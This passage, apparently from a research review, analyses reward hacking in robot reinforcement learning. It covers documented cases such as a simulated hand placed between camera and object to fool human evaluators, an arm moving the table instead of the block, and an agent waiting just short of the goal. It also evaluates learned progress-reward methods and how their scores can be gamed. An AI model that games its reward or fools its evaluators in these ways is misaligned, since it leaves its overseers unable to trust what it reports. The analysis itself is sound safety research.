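*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) start from a *reference policy*, an existing policy that behaves acceptably. They require the written and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the written reward produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

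This definition helps explain the flipped brick. If the reference policy only ever lifts bricks upright, the height of the bottom face may correlate almost perfectly with a real lift. The correlation provides no information about upside-down bricks, because the policy never flips one.

Liu and colleagues train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the written reward. Their guarantee covers only policies that keep to states and actions that sometimes occur under the reference policy. Outside that range, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

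*AI Finds A Way* provides more recent but less systematic evidence about capable agents. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes from several fields of machine learning and argue that the abilities of large pretrained models can make these failures worse. A collection of surprising cases can show that the problem persists, but not how often it occurs. In some of the cases, systems broke what their developers thought were constraints of the environment, and correcting the reward alone might not prevent this.

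### Telling a bad reward from bad training

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) separates the two faults in a simulated world small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and has to reach the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two squares are pits, which end the episode. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, normally −10 for entering a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.95.

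Jueng then changed the pit's reward to a positive number. With a pit reward of R, the return from walking to the nearest pit, four steps away, is

0.95³R − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²)

The return from walking to the goal is 6.38 in every case.

| Reward for the pit | Return from going to the pit | Best policy | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | Goal | Pit in all 10 runs |
| 20 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit in all 10 runs |

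The two returns are equal when the pit pays about 7.774. Below that value, a perfect learner would still go to the goal.

At 5, the trained agents still went to the pit. The pit was closer to the start and ended the episode, so they did not learn how much the goal was worth. Jueng first mistook this for reward hacking but now calls it an exploration failure. At 20, the agents had learned the best policy for the reward they were given, so more exploration would not have sent them to the goal.

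The reward of 5 still made the failure likely, because it encouraged the agent to enter pits that the designer wanted it to avoid. Better exploration or a negative reward for the pit could fix the behaviour, but if the pit's reward were 20, only a change to the rewards would.

Nobody can list every state of a real robot arm and calculate the best policy this way. A partial substitute is to score a demonstration of the intended task with the same reward function and discount factor, then compare its return with the trained policy's. If the demonstration has the higher return, the policy has not maximised the written reward, so training is at least part of the problem.

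Suppose instead that finishing earns a bonus of 10 after 15 steps, while holding the brick earns 0.25 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the demonstration earns a discounted total of 8.6, and holding earns 25. Because the trained arm earns more than the demonstration, the reward is probably at fault. A single comparison doesn't usually prove this, since a faster or more careful demonstration might have earned more. But here even an instant finish would earn only 10, so no demonstration could beat holding.

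### Whether shaping is to blame

Designers might hope to avoid these problems by rewarding only success. Trott and colleagues argue that such a sparse reward may be easy to design, because the designer only has to define what counts as a solution, but difficult to learn from. Their argument seems fair for reaching a position in a maze.

Defining success is harder when the robot has to measure it. A sparse reward for closing a box still favours an empty box. Jueng's pit is also part of the task reward, and the experiment has no shaping term. A simpler reward is not necessarily safer either, as Skalse and colleagues found that leaving terms out of a reward usually does not make it unhackable.

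A hobbyist's project log, *Problem and Setup*, records a misspecified reward on a real wheeled robot. The robot steered by camera at a fixed speed, and it first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have done forever with enough space. The builder considered this correct under the reward as written but wanted different behaviour, so part of the fix was to add a penalty that grew until the robot drove straight.

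Shaping can let a robot earn reward without finishing the task, for example by circling or by holding a brick indefinitely. The robot gains nothing from these behaviours if it receives reward only when it succeeds and success ends the episode. A potential-based shaping reward with the correct discount and final value also removes the gain, while still guiding the robot. Neither reward fixes a success test that accepts an upside-down brick or an empty box.

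## Recorded failures in other manipulation tasks

The flipped brick is one of several recorded cases in which a robot earned its reward for handling an object without doing what its designers wanted. Some of these failures came from a faulty reward, and others from a simulator that allowed something the designers had assumed was impossible, even though the reward described the task well enough. Dharna and colleagues separate the two kinds in their collection because a faulty reward usually needs rewriting, while a faulty environment needs a bug fixed or a constraint enforced. Failures can also come from the judgement of a person evaluating the robot's behaviour, as in a grasping task from 2017.

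### A grasp that only looked right

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without writing a reward function. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip, and the robot trained on the rewards from that network. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

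exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%. The full method also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Nothing else defined the task, so any consistent mistake by the evaluators would become part of the reward.

In a simulated grasping task, a robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The first-hand record of this failure is a short passage and an animation in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). On eight other, standard simulated tasks, 700 comparisons per task produced nearly the same results as training on the true reward, though there was only one run per task with real human feedback.

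Dharna and colleagues add that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, where a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The evaluators presumably preferred clips that appeared to show a grasp, so the network gave those clips high rewards. The short clips may have made the mistake easier, since a second or two may not be enough to see whether the object moves with the hand.

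Training can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive, though later retellings describe the hand as "pretending" to grasp. If the hand happens to cover the object in a few clips and the evaluators prefer those clips, training makes that position more common. The policy doesn't have to represent the camera or the person watching.

OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth, and kept the learning method the same. OpenAI reports that this solved the particular problem, but gives no figures for how often the robot faked a grasp before the change or succeeded after it.

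Rewards based on a neural network's judgement of images can fail in a similar way. Victoria Krakovna's public list of such failures, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes one from a 2019 blog post by Singh, in which a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was the probability of success estimated by a classifier, a network trained to tell pictures of the finished task from other pictures. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that raised the estimate to 100% without finishing the task. The classifier's training pictures of failure had not included that kind of arm position.

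### A block that moved with its table

In another entry in Krakovna's list, a simulated arm that had to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. The listed source is a bug report that Chopra filed in 2018 about FetchPush, a task in OpenAI's collection of training environments.

According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the usual reward for this family of tasks is −1 per step until the object is close enough to its goal, then 0. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the pushing task defines the goal as three coordinates for the block's final position. The reward therefore depends only on how close the block is to a fixed point in space. Moving the table 10 centimetres with the block on it counts as much as pushing the block 10 centimetres across the table.

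This reward has no shaping terms, and it expresses the task correctly as long as the table stays still. The designers assumed the table would not move, but the simulator allowed it to.

The learning algorithm may have contributed. The arm trained with hindsight experience replay, so an accidental knock that shifted the table could count as a successful example of moving the block to a new position. The random movements of an untrained arm could produce many such examples.

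The list's one-sentence entry for this case includes no fix. The bug report shows that a user saw the behaviour and considered it a defect, but such a report is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Constraints that did not hold

Krakovna's list includes a case, credited to Ecarlat and colleagues (2015), in which a robot arm with a deliberately disabled gripper found a way to hit a box so that the impact forced the gripper open. The researchers wanted to discover many different ways of handling objects and used an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varied behaviours and kept the useful ones.

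Disabling the gripper apparently removed the command to open it but left the fingers free to move under an outside force. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Forcing the gripper open is a useful discovery if the aim is to find any way to manipulate the box, but it doesn't show what an arm can do with closed fingers. To learn that, the researchers would have to lock the finger joints. The original source is a research paper, but the list took the story from a later collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues (2018).

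In a similar case from 2019, a simulated agent had to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. Human demonstrators had shown it how to do this. According to the passage that the list quotes from Le Paine and colleagues, a bug in the environment let the agent keep the sensor active after contact had ended by pressing an object against it precisely. The demonstrations helped the agent explore but did not limit it to the demonstrators' method.

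### A pancake in the air

The reward was more clearly at fault in a 2018 case, for which the list cites a post on a website run by the game engine company Unity. A simulated pancake-making robot threw its pancake as high as it could, which maximised the time before the pancake hit the floor.

Suppose the pan is 1 metre above the floor and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every second the pancake stays off the floor. A pancake that slips out of the pan lands after about 0.45 seconds. If the robot throws it to 5 metres above the floor, it lands after about 1.9 seconds. A robot that can't yet keep a pancake in the pan therefore earns about four times as much by throwing it.

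But a pancake lying in the pan is also off the floor. If time in the pan counts, a robot that keeps the pan level for 10 seconds earns a reward of 10, and it would have to throw the pancake more than 120 metres up to match this with a single throw. Throwing would then be a local optimum, and the failure would come partly from training, as it probably did with the flipped brick. If time in the pan does not count, throwing may be the best policy.

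Better training would not have taught the robot to flip pancakes in either case, because turning the pancake over does not increase the reward. A reward for a half-turn that ends with the pancake back in the pan would match the task better. The list does not mention a fix, and a short web post with a video is only anecdotal evidence.

### Loopholes planted on purpose

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a more controlled case, in which a simulated arm normally earned reward for reaching a target without large, energy-intensive movements. The researchers added a reward of 50 for keeping the end of the arm inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps. This region, which was the same in every episode, represented a button that a robot could hold down to tamper with its own reward.

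Random movements are very unlikely to hold the arm in the region for that long. Yet TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently found the extra reward once the target happened to lie inside the region in one of the episodes. An arm that has learned the intended task goes to the target and stays there, so it collects the extra reward of 50 when the target is inside the region. It can then learn to return to the region when the target is somewhere else.

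Such a rare coincidence becomes likely over a long training run. If the region covered 1% of the area where targets appear, there would be a 95% chance of at least one target landing inside it within 300 episodes. Watching an untrained arm would reveal almost nothing about this risk, because the arm needs some skill at the intended task before it finds the loophole.

The same researchers also imitated a faulty sensor in a simulated task that rewards moving forward. When the contact forces on the body exceeded 400 and the forward speed was above 3.5, the robot received a bonus of ten times the force, or more than 4,000 in a single step. The policy trained with this bonus did worse at the original task than one trained without it.

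These experiments are good evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit a large enough loophole if it can reach it. They don't show how often designers create such loopholes by accident, because the researchers put these ones in deliberately.

### Real robots

Training on real hardware avoids simulator bugs, but a reward can still go wrong if the robot's sensors miss something important. Krakovna's list includes two wheeled robots with this problem. In one case, Vamplew (2004) rewarded a Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked track. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it learned to back up along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, avoiding the curve ahead. Its sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position along the track, so Vamplew added a reward for choosing to move forward.

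A hobbyist described the other case on Twitter. He connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, then rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Similarly, a robot arm penalised only for contact at its fingertips could knock things over with its elbow without losing reward.

Unexpected shortcuts through the environment can occur in physical hardware as well as in software. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) that used a real electronic circuit rather than a robot. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary method to configure the circuit as an oscillator, which should generate its own steady signal. The method instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement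 to earn a high score.

### Where the division blurs

The reward and the environment together define a task, so changing either can often remove the same failure. The table lists some possible changes, but only the depth lines are a documented fix.

| Behaviour | Change to the reward | Change to the environment or the view |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the table to bring the block to its target | Measure the block's position relative to the table | Fix the table to the floor |
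| Keeps a wall sensor active without touching it | Reward the positions of the blocks, not the sensor's signal | Correct the sensor's code |
| Holds its hand in front of the object | Require the object to rise with the hand | Add depth lines or a second camera |
| Drives backwards to avoid its bumpers | Penalise reversing | Fit a bumper at the back |

Dharna and colleagues call the distinction between environment faults and reward faults fuzzy, and they sometimes classify a case by how the researchers repaired it. For example, agents in a StarCraft II battle simulation learned to leave the area where they had control, because the game's built-in program then took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the area's boundary, so the case counts as an environment fault. Dharna and colleagues say they would have counted it as a reward fault if the researchers had penalised the agents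 for leaving.

In another example, simulated hide-and-seek players picked up a wall and ran away behind it across an endless plain. The researchers added both boundaries and a penalty for going beyond them, so this case fits either group.

For someone repairing a robot, what each change still allows matters more than the label. If the block's position is measured relative to the table, the arm gains nothing by moving both together, but it might still jerk the table so that the block slides across it. Fastening the table to the floor prevents both, provided that nothing else in the scene can move the block unexpectedly.

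The division is useful when moving a policy from simulation to hardware. A policy that relies on a bug in a simulated sensor will fail as soon as it runs with a working sensor, but one that has learned to drive backwards will still do so on a real floor, and may look competent.

### What the collections can establish

Krakovna explains in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she combined several earlier lists and wanted behaviours that are clearly hacks, not just poor solutions. After the list attracted public attention, readers sent in more examples. This is a sensible way to collect instructive failures, but it favours those that are strange, easy to explain and visible on video. The list is unlikely to include a grip that is slightly too loose for the next step, or a reward that a designer corrected after an hour because the arm was obviously doing the wrong thing.

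A list of recorded failures leaves out successful training runs and misses an unknown number of failures. Nobody knows the total number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The same few cases would be compatible with a failure in one project in ten or one in a thousand.

The sample of manipulation failures is also small and old. A public copy of Krakovna's list has about 60 entries, and about seven of them, including the brick, involve grasping, pushing, stacking or tossing objects. The most recent of those seven is from 2019. Dharna and colleagues' collection is newer and better documented, since researchers supplied 16 of its 26 accounts directly. However, Dharna and colleagues sort only twelve cases into reward faults and environment faults, and the 2017 grasping task is the only one of these that involves a robot hand. Six of the twelve also appear in Krakovna's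 list, so the two collections are not independent evidence.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to count failures systematically. They ran automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including video games and simulated robots. The density of the reward and how well it matched the true objective strongly affected how often reward hacking occurred, with an effect size of 1.24 standard deviations.

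Unlike the anecdotes, a count of this kind has a known denominator, but it depends on the detectors. Shihab and colleagues use six categories, including specification gaming, proxy optimisation and objective misalignment, and the flipped brick would fit all three. Their rate applies to the environments they chose, with an average of about 1,000 episodes in each, so it can't be applied to a laboratory that trains one arm on one task for much longer.

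Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers now expect a reward function to have exploitable loopholes. This is informed opinion, not a measurement, but the collections support the narrower claim that a reward can look sound for a long time before a learner finds the flaw. In the video game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more often than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It had learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which made the monsters around it change their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. Other algorithms had trained in the same environment without discovering this.

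## Rewards learned from demonstrations or written by models

In most of the recorded cases, people wrote the faulty reward by hand. Many newer robots instead train on rewards computed by a network that estimates progress from video, or by a program that a language model wrote. Designers then don't have to choose distances, bonuses and weights for each new task, but some of the same mistakes still occur and are harder to find.

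### Training a progress model

A *progress model* is a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the block in the drawer", and returns a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the task advances. Its training data are mostly videos of successful attempts, with a target number for every frame.

The simplest target is based on elapsed time. In a demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the target t/T. *RoboLongR* uses (t/T)² in its first training round, which gives the frame halfway through a target of 0.25 and the last frame a target of 1. The network learns to predict these targets from the images, and its output later serves as the robot's reward.

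If progress is measured by the time elapsed in a demonstration, nobody has to define a grasp or measure the height of a brick. But when the demonstrator fumbles for ten seconds, those seconds still count as progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having people mark when each step of the task ends. Each step then counts for an equal share of the total progress, however long it took.

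### The empty drawer

In one of *RoboLongR*'s tasks, an arm has to open a drawer, put an object inside and close the drawer. If each part takes a third of the demonstration, the squared targets reach 0.11 when the drawer is open, 0.44 when the object is in and 1 when the drawer is shut.

A closed drawer looks the same from outside whether it is full or empty, so an arm that opens the drawer and shuts it again produces images much like the end of a demonstration. The model may give these images a score close to 1, even though they show the object still on the table. In the demonstrations, a drawer that closes after being open always has the object in it, so a network with access to the earlier frames can fit its targets without checking for the object.

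This is the same mistake as rewarding a closed lid on an empty box, except that here nobody wrote the faulty condition. It also resembles the grasping task in which human evaluators mistook a hand in front of an object for a grasp.

### Shuffled stages and a memory of earlier steps

*RoboLongR* adds examples with steps in the wrong order to the training data. It cuts each demonstration into segments and, half the time, adds a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped. The drawer video might then show opening, closing and placing, in that order. Targets before the first displaced frame stay the same, and the rest are zero. The same closing movement has a high target in the original and a zero target in the copy, so the network has to take account of what came before.

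It therefore needs a memory. The network can directly compare up to 100 recent frames, which cover ten seconds at the real robot's ten steps a second. A recurrent module carries information from further back by passing a summary from one stretch of video to the next.

The shuffled videos differ slightly from real mistakes. The closing segment comes from a successful demonstration, so the object is still in the drawer, and the video jumps visibly where the segments meet. The network could learn to give low scores to jumps instead of missing steps. To discourage this, the researchers also replaced some segments with the matching segment from another successful demonstration. These videos also contain jumps, but their targets stay high because the steps are in the right order.

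The researchers then tested the model on 180 new demonstrations and altered copies of them. They compared it with ReWiND, a 2025 progress model that uses partly reversed videos as negative examples.

| Measurement | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in average score after changing the order of segments | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Drop after a replacement that keeps the order | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Pairs in which the correct order scored higher | 55% | 90% |
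| Mean squared error on correct demonstrations | 0.021 | 0.023 |

RoboLongR's model responded much more strongly to a change of order than to a jump alone, although the jumps in the two kinds of video were not identical. ReWiND was slightly more accurate on correct demonstrations but barely beat chance at recognising the correct order. Testing both models only on successful attempts would not have revealed this difference in recognising order, which is what matters for the empty drawer.

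The zero targets can also penalise an acceptable order. When an arm sets a table, it may not matter whether the fork or the knife comes first, but if every demonstration starts with the fork, a shuffled copy that puts the knife first trains the model to score that order zero.

### Correcting the reward during practice

Once a policy starts to practise, it produces attempts unlike anything in the demonstrations. *RoboLongR* therefore compares the progress scores with a separate signal of whether each attempt succeeded. It flags any failed attempt whose score rose above 0.65 at some point. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, one training step pushes the model's scores for all three attempts towards zero.

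The signal shows that the attempt failed but not where it went wrong, so the correction also lowers the scores for the parts that went well, such as opening the drawer.

Any unflagged attempt resets the count, so the correction works best against a mistake that the policy makes nearly every time. If the arm has a 50% chance of closing an empty drawer on each attempt, it needs 14 attempts on average to do so three times in a row. With a 20% chance, it needs about 155, but the real robot had only 120 practice attempts per task.

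### How well RoboLongR worked

The researchers trained the reward on 88 simulated tasks and on recordings of real robots, then tested it on 18 other simulated tasks. The training tasks include opening a drawer and closing one, so some of the test tasks combine familiar parts. The researchers first trained each policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then trained it for 200,000 steps with the learning algorithm PPO.

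| Reward during practice | Average success on 18 tasks |
|---|---|
| No practice, imitation alone | 7.8% |
| Success only | 6.8% |
| LIV | 2.9% |
| RoboLongR's network, trained to recognise stages instead of shuffled order | 20.1% |
| ReWiND | 22.6% |
| RoboLongR | 31.8% |

LIV, from 2023, is a pretrained model that links images with language, and here it supplied rewards without any training on the tasks. The policies performed worse after practising with these rewards than they had after imitation. This may be partly because the researchers rescaled LIV's scores within each attempt, so the best moment of a failed attempt earned as much as the best moment of a successful one.

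RoboLongR beat ReWiND by 14.2 percentage points on tasks whose parts must happen in a set order and by 4.2 points on tasks with a more flexible order. The two groups of tasks also require different movements, so order may not explain the whole gap. Removing one component at a time gives more direct evidence. Average success fell to 24.3% without the shuffled videos, 28.4% without the correction and 28.9% without the recurrent memory.

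On a real arm, across four tasks with ten trials each, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10 of 40. On the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded seven times and ReWiND twice. The 95% confidence intervals for the overall success rates, 42% to 72% and 14% to 40%, do not overlap, but ten trials are too few to settle the comparison on any single task. The real-arm tests did not include imitation alone, so they compare two progress models and do not show how much practice helped.

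Appearances could still distort the model's score. In one failed attempt to wipe a board, the score rose slightly towards the end as the board began to look clean, though it stayed below the score for a successful attempt.

### Waiting just short of the goal

RoboLongR gives the robot its progress score as the reward at every step, and success ends the episode without a bonus. The researchers acknowledge that a long, high-scoring attempt that never completes the task can therefore earn more total reward than an early success.

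The incentive to wait is large. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an arm that is one step from finishing and has a score of 0.9 earns about 1 by finishing, but about 57 by waiting for 100 steps. Even a score of 0.6, too low for the correction to flag, adds up to 38 over 100 steps.

The correction catches an arm that waits at 0.9 until time runs out, because the attempt then fails with a high score. But an arm that waits at 0.9 and finishes just before the limit counts as a success, so the reported success rates would not reveal the delay. They do show that waiting until time ran out did not become the dominant behaviour, since success rose well above the level of imitation. Starting from demonstrations that finished the task may have helped, but the reward itself still encourages the policies to slow down.

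### Rewarding the change in progress

A robot gains less from waiting if the reward depends on the change in progress. Tan and colleagues trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people at work. The model compares two moments in an attempt and estimates what fraction of the remaining task the robot has completed between them, or what fraction of its earlier progress it has lost. A rise in progress from 0.5 to 0.75 completes half of the remaining task and scores +0.5, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 loses half of the earlier progress and scores −0.5.

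The program turns these answers into three estimates of total progress, one measured from the previous moment, one from the start and one from the goal, and averages them. With this average as the potential Φ, the reward is

r = success reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the potential-based form, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Tan and colleagues warn against using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) alone, because the robot may reach a fairly good state and stay there instead of risking the last step.

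For example, an arm might be holding a peg above its hole with a progress score of 0.9. If it tries to insert the peg, it succeeds with probability p and the episode ends. If it fails, it drops the peg for good and progress falls to zero. The table shows what each choice earns from that point on. Any success reward is 1, and the last row sets the potential to zero at success.

| Reward | Wait for ever | Succeed | Fail | Trying is better if |
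|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | p > 0.9 |
| Success reward + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | p > 0.45 |
| Success reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | p > 0 |

With the full form, the arm should try however small its chance of success, as it should under the success reward alone.

When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant form in a test on three real tasks, average success fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The policies reached states that were good enough and stopped. The simpler reward Tan and colleagues analyse lacks both γ and the success reward. If they also used it in this test, the missing success reward may account for much of the drop.

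Across eight real tasks, their full method succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for a success-only reward. The success-only results came from a different training method, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but their method needed 395 practice attempts instead of 560 to reach four-fifths of the final rate.

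### What the guarantee assumes

Tan and colleagues' proof covers attempts that never end. For real attempts, the program has to set the final potential to zero.

The proof also assumes that progress depends only on the current state. But one of the three estimates builds on the previous one, so the same scene can get different scores depending on how the robot reached it. The shaping rewards can still cancel, as they can with a potential that changes during training. However, a network that predicts the return from the current images alone can't account for these differences in score, so its predictions become noisier.

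The definition of success matters more. To let robots train without constant supervision, Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when the model's progress estimate reaches 0.95. Potential-based shaping then preserves the best policy for reaching that score, whether or not the robot has done the task. If the model gives a closed but empty drawer a score of 0.96, the robot earns the success reward for closing the drawer with nothing in it.

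On 180 recorded attempts at three tasks, the model classified the outcome correctly 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one. Its error rate may be higher during training, because a policy learns to repeat any failure that the model labels a success.

Tan and colleagues recognise this risk and describe an optional safeguard. It compares the estimate measured from the start with the one measured from the goal, and gives little weight to the new estimate when the two disagree. This should help in unfamiliar scenes, where the two estimates tend to diverge. The safeguard doesn't help if both estimates are wrong in the same way, which seems quite possible with a closed drawer.

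### Potentials written as code

A language model can also write the reward as a program. Two early systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, did this in 2023. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, point out that such methods generally need exact object positions and a lot of practice in simulation, which a real robot can't provide. Their method, FLORA, needs only five video demonstrations.

FLORA tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions. The language model GPT-4.1 writes a short program that turns these positions into a potential, and a separate optimiser adjusts the constants in the program. The language model then revises the program based on the results, and the cycle repeats. The process takes one to eight hours per task.

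A program scores well if its potential rises steadily during the demonstrations, it identifies the current stage correctly, and it rarely produces a negative shaping reward. GPT-4.1 also supplies the stage labels, which were correct 84.7% of the time.

All of these criteria use demonstrations of the task, so they don't directly test how the program scores a failure. Xu and colleagues tested this separately on successful, partly successful and random attempts in simulation, comparing FLORA's programs with a neural network trained on the same tracked points for the same criteria. The network's scores followed the demonstrations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97, but its ranking of good and bad attempts agreed less well with the simulator's reward, at 0.60 against 0.80. As with ReWiND, a close fit to successful attempts was a poor guide to how the model would score failures.

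#### Milestones that stay reached

Xu and colleagues also changed how the potential enters the reward. With an ordinary potential, an arm that lifts an object but drops it at the last step gets about the same total shaping reward as one that never grasped it. They argue that this makes training unstable, because the learner gets no credit for partial success.

They therefore added a counter, m, for the highest milestone the robot has reached so far. The counter never goes down, and it has its own potential Ψ, so the shaping reward gains the term

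γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

They state a theorem that the best policies remain the best if the state includes the counter. This follows from the usual cancellation, which also means that the arm gradually loses the reward for reaching a milestone, just as it lost the shaping reward for holding a brick.

The milestone therefore delays the loss of credit but does not prevent it. The robot loses the credit a little at a time, rather than when the object falls, as it would with an ordinary potential. These smaller, later deductions may well be easier to learn from, and training was steadier with the milestone in tests on two simulated tasks. The program still has to deduct the remaining credit when an attempt ends.

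Xu and colleagues say their formulation eliminates reward hacking "by construction", but at most it eliminates hacking of the shaping reward. In their experiments on a real arm, a classifier supplied the success-only reward, and no form of shaping corrects a classifier's mistakes.

#### Results and limits

On the two easier tasks, opening a box and inserting a peg, the real arm learned faster with FLORA's reward than with ReWiND's, but the final result was the same. After 20 minutes of practice with FLORA's reward, it succeeded in all 20 trials of each task. With ReWiND's reward, it succeeded in 8 and 5 trials respectively after 20 minutes, and in all 20 of each after 40 minutes. On the harder task of unscrewing a light bulb, it succeeded in 9 of 20 trials after an hour with FLORA's reward and in none with ReWiND's.

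The same box-opening program also worked with different boxes, positions and camera angles. After 30 minutes of practice in each new situation, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials, compared with 0 to 10 for ReWiND. This depended on varied demonstrations. The program for a simulated lever-pulling task ranked attempts from new starting positions poorly if the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the usual range.

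FLORA assumes that a task never requires undoing progress. If a peg jams, the arm has to pull it out before trying again, but this lowers the potential, so the movement is penalised. With exact policy invariance, pulling the peg out is still part of the best policy, but the penalty makes it harder to discover. Demonstrations that attach a table's legs in one order can likewise discourage other orders. The tracked points also become less reliable when something blocks the camera's view.

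### Splitting a long task into parts

If a robot arm is rewarded for closing a drawer only after something is inside, it gains less by skipping a step. *GORDON* reduces the incentive to skip steps by automatically finding the parts of a task and training a separate policy for each.

It represents each frame as a set of objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot so that arm movements don't look like progress. A network encodes this arrangement, and the reward is higher when the encoding is closer to that of the final arrangement in the demonstrations. In long tasks, the reward tends to jump when the robot completes a stage. *GORDON* divides the demonstrations at these jumps and learns a new reward for each part. During a full attempt, the policy for the next part starts only after the program detects that the previous part is complete.

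On four long simulated tasks, the combined policies succeeded in 74.4% of attempts on average, compared with 49.0% for policies trained with hand-written rewards for hand-chosen parts, which used exact information from the simulator. This shows that automatic splitting can work well, but *GORDON* also took its object positions from the simulator, and a camera would locate objects less accurately. When the researchers added moderate errors to the positions, *GORDON*'s reward still separated good attempts from bad ones about as well.

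Rewarding closeness to the final arrangement was not enough by itself. In a task that involved opening a box and placing two shoes in it, policies trained without a completion bonus opened the box in 86.4% of attempts, but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% and never completed the task. With a bonus from a classifier trained to recognise the end of each part, the combined policies succeeded in 81.5% of attempts. Splitting a task into parts therefore still requires a way to recognise success, and it adds a check after every part.

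#### Credit for the parts already done

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use one model for all the parts of a task. The user supplies a list of K subtasks in words. The model selects the first unfinished one and estimates its progress p. If k subtasks come before it, total progress is

P = (k + p) / K

In one of their tasks, an arm assembles a toy airplane in nine steps. When it has finished six and is halfway through inserting a screw, total progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, but the arm keeps its credit for the first six steps.

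To create the training labels, annotators mark where each subtask ends and where the robot performs badly or loses progress, and a program converts these marks into a progress curve. The labels don't depend on elapsed time. Annotators needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video to make the marks, compared with 2.6 minutes to enter progress scores directly.

During training, if the model selects a subtask that comes after the unfinished one, the progress target for that subtask is zero. This helps with the empty drawer only if the model also selects the right subtask. If it selects "close the drawer" while the object is still outside, k is already 2 and total progress is at least 2/3, even if the model correctly estimates zero progress on closing it. On a ten-step toy car task, the model selected the right subtask 69% of the time without examples of the task, and 95% of the time after training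 on 15 labelled recordings.

The formula also assumes that finished parts stay finished. If the airplane's wing falls off while the arm is inserting the screw, the arm still gets credit for the wing unless the model returns to that subtask.

Splitting the estimate into two parts also helped a general-purpose model that had no training on these tasks. When Cao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to estimate overall progress on the toy car, its typical error was 1.58 steps out of ten. When it first chose the current step and then estimated progress within that step, the error fell to 0.52. But each estimate took about 42 seconds, and scoring one attempt cost about 38 dollars, which would make long training runs very expensive. Grana's smaller model took 0.16 seconds per estimate.

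The evidence that better progress estimates lead to better policies is weaker. Cao and colleagues used Grana's scores to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each recorded action. In the first round, policies trained this way succeeded in 7 of 12 trials each on the airplane and the car, compared with 5 of 12 without the scores. In the second round, they succeeded in 9 trials on the airplane and 8 on the car, compared with 6 and 5 without the scores. All four comparisons favour Grana, but with only 12 trials per result, each difference could easily be due to chance.

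In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues trained policies on rewards calculated from recorded attempts, using P(s′) − P(s) without the discount factor, the form that Tan and colleagues warn against. The policies still did well, succeeding in 13 of 20 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on the other. But they learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they could not repeatedly try new behaviour and learn which mistakes the model rewarded. These results may therefore be a poor guide to how the same reward would work over a long period of practice.

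### Fewer settings, but less visible mistakes

Learned rewards remove much of the work of tuning weights, but designers still have to make some decisions. RoboLongR needs a threshold of 0.65 and a rule about three failures, Tan and colleagues' method needs a score that counts as success, and Grana needs a list of subtasks. Designers can reuse most of these settings across tasks, so they still save work.

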